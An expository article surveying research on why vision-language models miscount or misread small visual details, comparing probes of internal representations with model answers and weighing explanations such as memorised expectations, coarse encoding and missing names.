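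Prompting did little to reduce the bias. Telling the models to rely only on what is visible added 1.87 points, and asking them to double-check added 2.70. Even when shown the normal and altered animals side by side and asked whether they had the same number of legs, the models correctly answered no in only 11.76% of cases.

Tripling the width and height of the images, from 384 to 1,152 pixels on the longer side, raised accuracy only from 15.43% to 18.28%. Removing the background raised accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and cut the share of answers recalled from memory by more than half. Most counts were still wrong, so memory can't be the only obstacle. Size may matter too, since accuracy was 17.57% for shoe logos and 0.44% for car logos, which take up less of the image.

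The misleading expectation can also come from the image itself. One category uses newly invented grids in which the number of dots or marks follows a regular pattern except in one cell. More than half of the wrong answers about that cell matched the surrounding pattern.

Vo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended strongly to all five circles in an Audi logo with a fifth circle added, but answered "4". The evidence is a set of selected heatmaps from one model, and the paper doesn't report how often this happens. Strong attention to all five circles also doesn't show that the model registered five of them.

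GPT-4.1's accuracy on the animals rose from 9.52% to 60.81% after it received a four-legged example, a five-legged example and a hint that the animal was unusual. This result is less decisive than it looks because 68 of the 91 animals have five legs, so copying the answer from the five-legged example every time would score 75%.

Models that mark each object before counting provide better evidence that the legs are visible. Molmo-72B, an open model trained to point at objects, counted the legs correctly in 90% of the cases where it pointed. OpenAI's o4-mini could crop and zoom, but did so on only 29.66% of questions. Its accuracy was 51.59% on those and 25.08% overall, though the questions where it zoomed may have been easier.

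These models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5, the best general-purpose model in the study, reached 30.72%. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found the same pattern with classic illusions, where many models kept their answer after an edit made it wrong.

### Does the detail survive in the encoder?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors while the model stays fixed. If a probe can tell five legs from four, the vectors contain that information in some form. Vo and colleagues trained probes on a small version of LLaVA-OneVision, using 5,598 images of mammals with four or five legs. For comparison, they repeated the test with drawings of four or five rectangles. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50.

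| Source of the answer | Animals | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder | 95.26 | 99.42 |
| Probe after the connector | 91.24 | 98.41 |
| Probe on the last language-model layer | 89.08 | 100.00 |
| The model itself | 49.71 | 65.52 |

The model answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals, although its encoder's output was enough to distinguish them from four-legged ones. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides the visual evidence.

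There are two reasons for caution. First, an image editor added the extra legs, so the probe may partly detect traces of editing. Code drew the rectangles, so they have no such traces. Second, the model trails the probe by 34 points on the rectangles, which have no familiar count to remember, so something other than memory must cause some of the gap. The cause may be that the probe had thousands of labeled examples of this exact task and the model had none.

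Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, mostly avoided training a probe. In three of their six tasks, a model must pick which of four marked points in one photograph matches a marked point in another. To read the answer directly from the encoder, they chose the option whose patch vector was most similar to that of the reference point. They paired each of four encoders with the same language model and kept the encoders unchanged, so the readout and the full model used identical vectors. The table shows accuracy for CLIP, in percent.

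| Task | Encoder readout | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same part on different objects of one kind | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Same point in two views of a scene | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| Parts with the same function | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
| Which object is closer (trained readout) | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
| Matching art style | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 |
| Odd object out | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 |

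On most of these tasks, the full model did about as well with a blank image as with the real one. But similar readouts generally still worked on vectors from inside the language model, so the information was still present there. Fu and colleagues then trained the encoder, the connector or the language model on 5,000 examples per task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. On most tasks, training the language model helped more than training either of the other parts, which suggests that the main limit was how the language model used the visual vectors. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) also places the problem where vision meets language, based on probes of four models that judge the slant of textured surfaces.

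The language model isn't always the weak part. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) reports that the language model can largely compensate when CLIP's vectors carry less context.

### Is a missing name the problem?

In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that models use visual detail well only when they can name it. They tested this by asking models to find a shape from one image in a second image. Some shapes were familiar, such as stars and circles, and others were random closed curves ("squiggles").

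Qwen3-VL-2B matched 54.1% of familiar shapes when it answered directly and 97.3% when it first reasoned in words. On squiggles it scored 29.0% answering directly and 27.3% with reasoning, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. But the right squiggle could be identified 74.2% of the time by comparing the model's hidden vectors at the marked shapes. For Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning in words lowered accuracy on squiggles from 57.1% to 37.7%, apparently because the model invented descriptions that led to wrong answers.

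The researchers then taught Qwen3-VL-2B arbitrary names for the squiggles, using tasks that involved no matching between images. Direct accuracy rose from 29.0% to 86.0% with ordinary nouns such as "cup", and to 62.8% with random strings. Names weren't essential, since training on 1,000 examples of the matching task itself gave 98.7% on new squiggles and more than 90% on simple mazes, which weren't in the training data.

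In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026), who is not one of the ViCrop researchers, disputes the explanation. Comparing vectors at the marked shapes gives the readout their locations, which the model has to find itself. The matching squiggles are also identical pixel for pixel, so this comparison already succeeds at the encoder's output and mostly measures the input. A fairer probe reads only the position where the model's answer begins. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% of squiggle questions correctly, while this probe reached 64%. The gap was almost the same for familiar shapes, so the squiggles' lack of names doesn't explain it.

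Zhang also tested whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Removing it from the hidden state, or making it two or four times as strong, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. A successful probe thus shows that information is present, but not that it affects the answer.

With photographs of different objects of the same kind, however, the information did not reach the answer position. The vectors of the image regions contained the right match more often than the model's answers did, but the probe at the answer position did no better than the model. Training only the few attention heads that compare the two images, 0.02% of the parameters, raised accuracy by 25 to 28 points. "Attended but not used" therefore covers at least two faults, one in carrying information to the answer position and one in using it there.

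### Telling the cases apart

A model can give a wrong answer about a small detail because the tokens don't contain the detail, because they contain it too coarsely to read, or because the model extracts it correctly but then overrides it. The table lists what we would expect to observe in each case.

| Test | Not encoded | Too coarse to read | Read but overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the target's tokens | Fails | Succeeds in part | Succeeds |
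| Enlarging pixels the model already has, with the surroundings still in view | No help | Helps | Little help |
| Removing the surroundings without enlarging | No help | Little help | Helps |
| What a crop from the original supplies | Lost pixels | More tokens | Fewer misleading cues |

A crop from the original photograph supplies all three, so it can help whatever the cause.

The probe is less reliable than the table suggests, because it may fail even when the features contain the information. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) makes this point about its own probes, which read averaged features. Averaging over a whole photograph would especially weaken the signal from a detail that occupies one or two tokens.

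The wrong answer itself doesn't settle the matter either. When the view is blurred, the usual answer is often the best guess. Suppose a model combined expectation and evidence by Bayes' rule:

odds after looking = odds before looking × strength of the evidence

If one dog in a thousand had five legs, the odds of five legs before looking at the image would be about 0.001. A blurred view that favors five legs by 50 to 1 raises the odds to 0.05, so "four" is still 20 times as probable. A sharp view that favors five by 10,000 to 1 raises the odds to 10, and the answer becomes "five". A crop that hides the rest of the dog can also change the answer to "five" without being any sharper, because it weakens the expectation of four legs. If the odds of five are 1 to 20 when the animal can't be identified, the same blurred view raises them to 2.5. Real models needn't calculate this way, but the example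 shows that coarse evidence and strong expectations can produce an error together, and that fixing either one may be enough to correct it.

Changing resolution and surroundings separately is more informative than changing both at once. On the altered images of Vo and colleagues, removing the background helped about seven times as much as tripling the resolution. For small details, Ge and colleagues found instead that enlargement helped more than isolation. The questions probably explain much of the difference, since a dog's leg count is far more predictable than the color of a stranger's glove.

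An experiment could measure both causes at once by putting an expected and an unexpected word on the same street sign, at several sizes. If the model misread the unexpected word only when the sign was small, coarse visual evidence would be the likelier cause. If it still gave the expected word when the letters were large and clear, its bias toward expected words would be overriding legible text.
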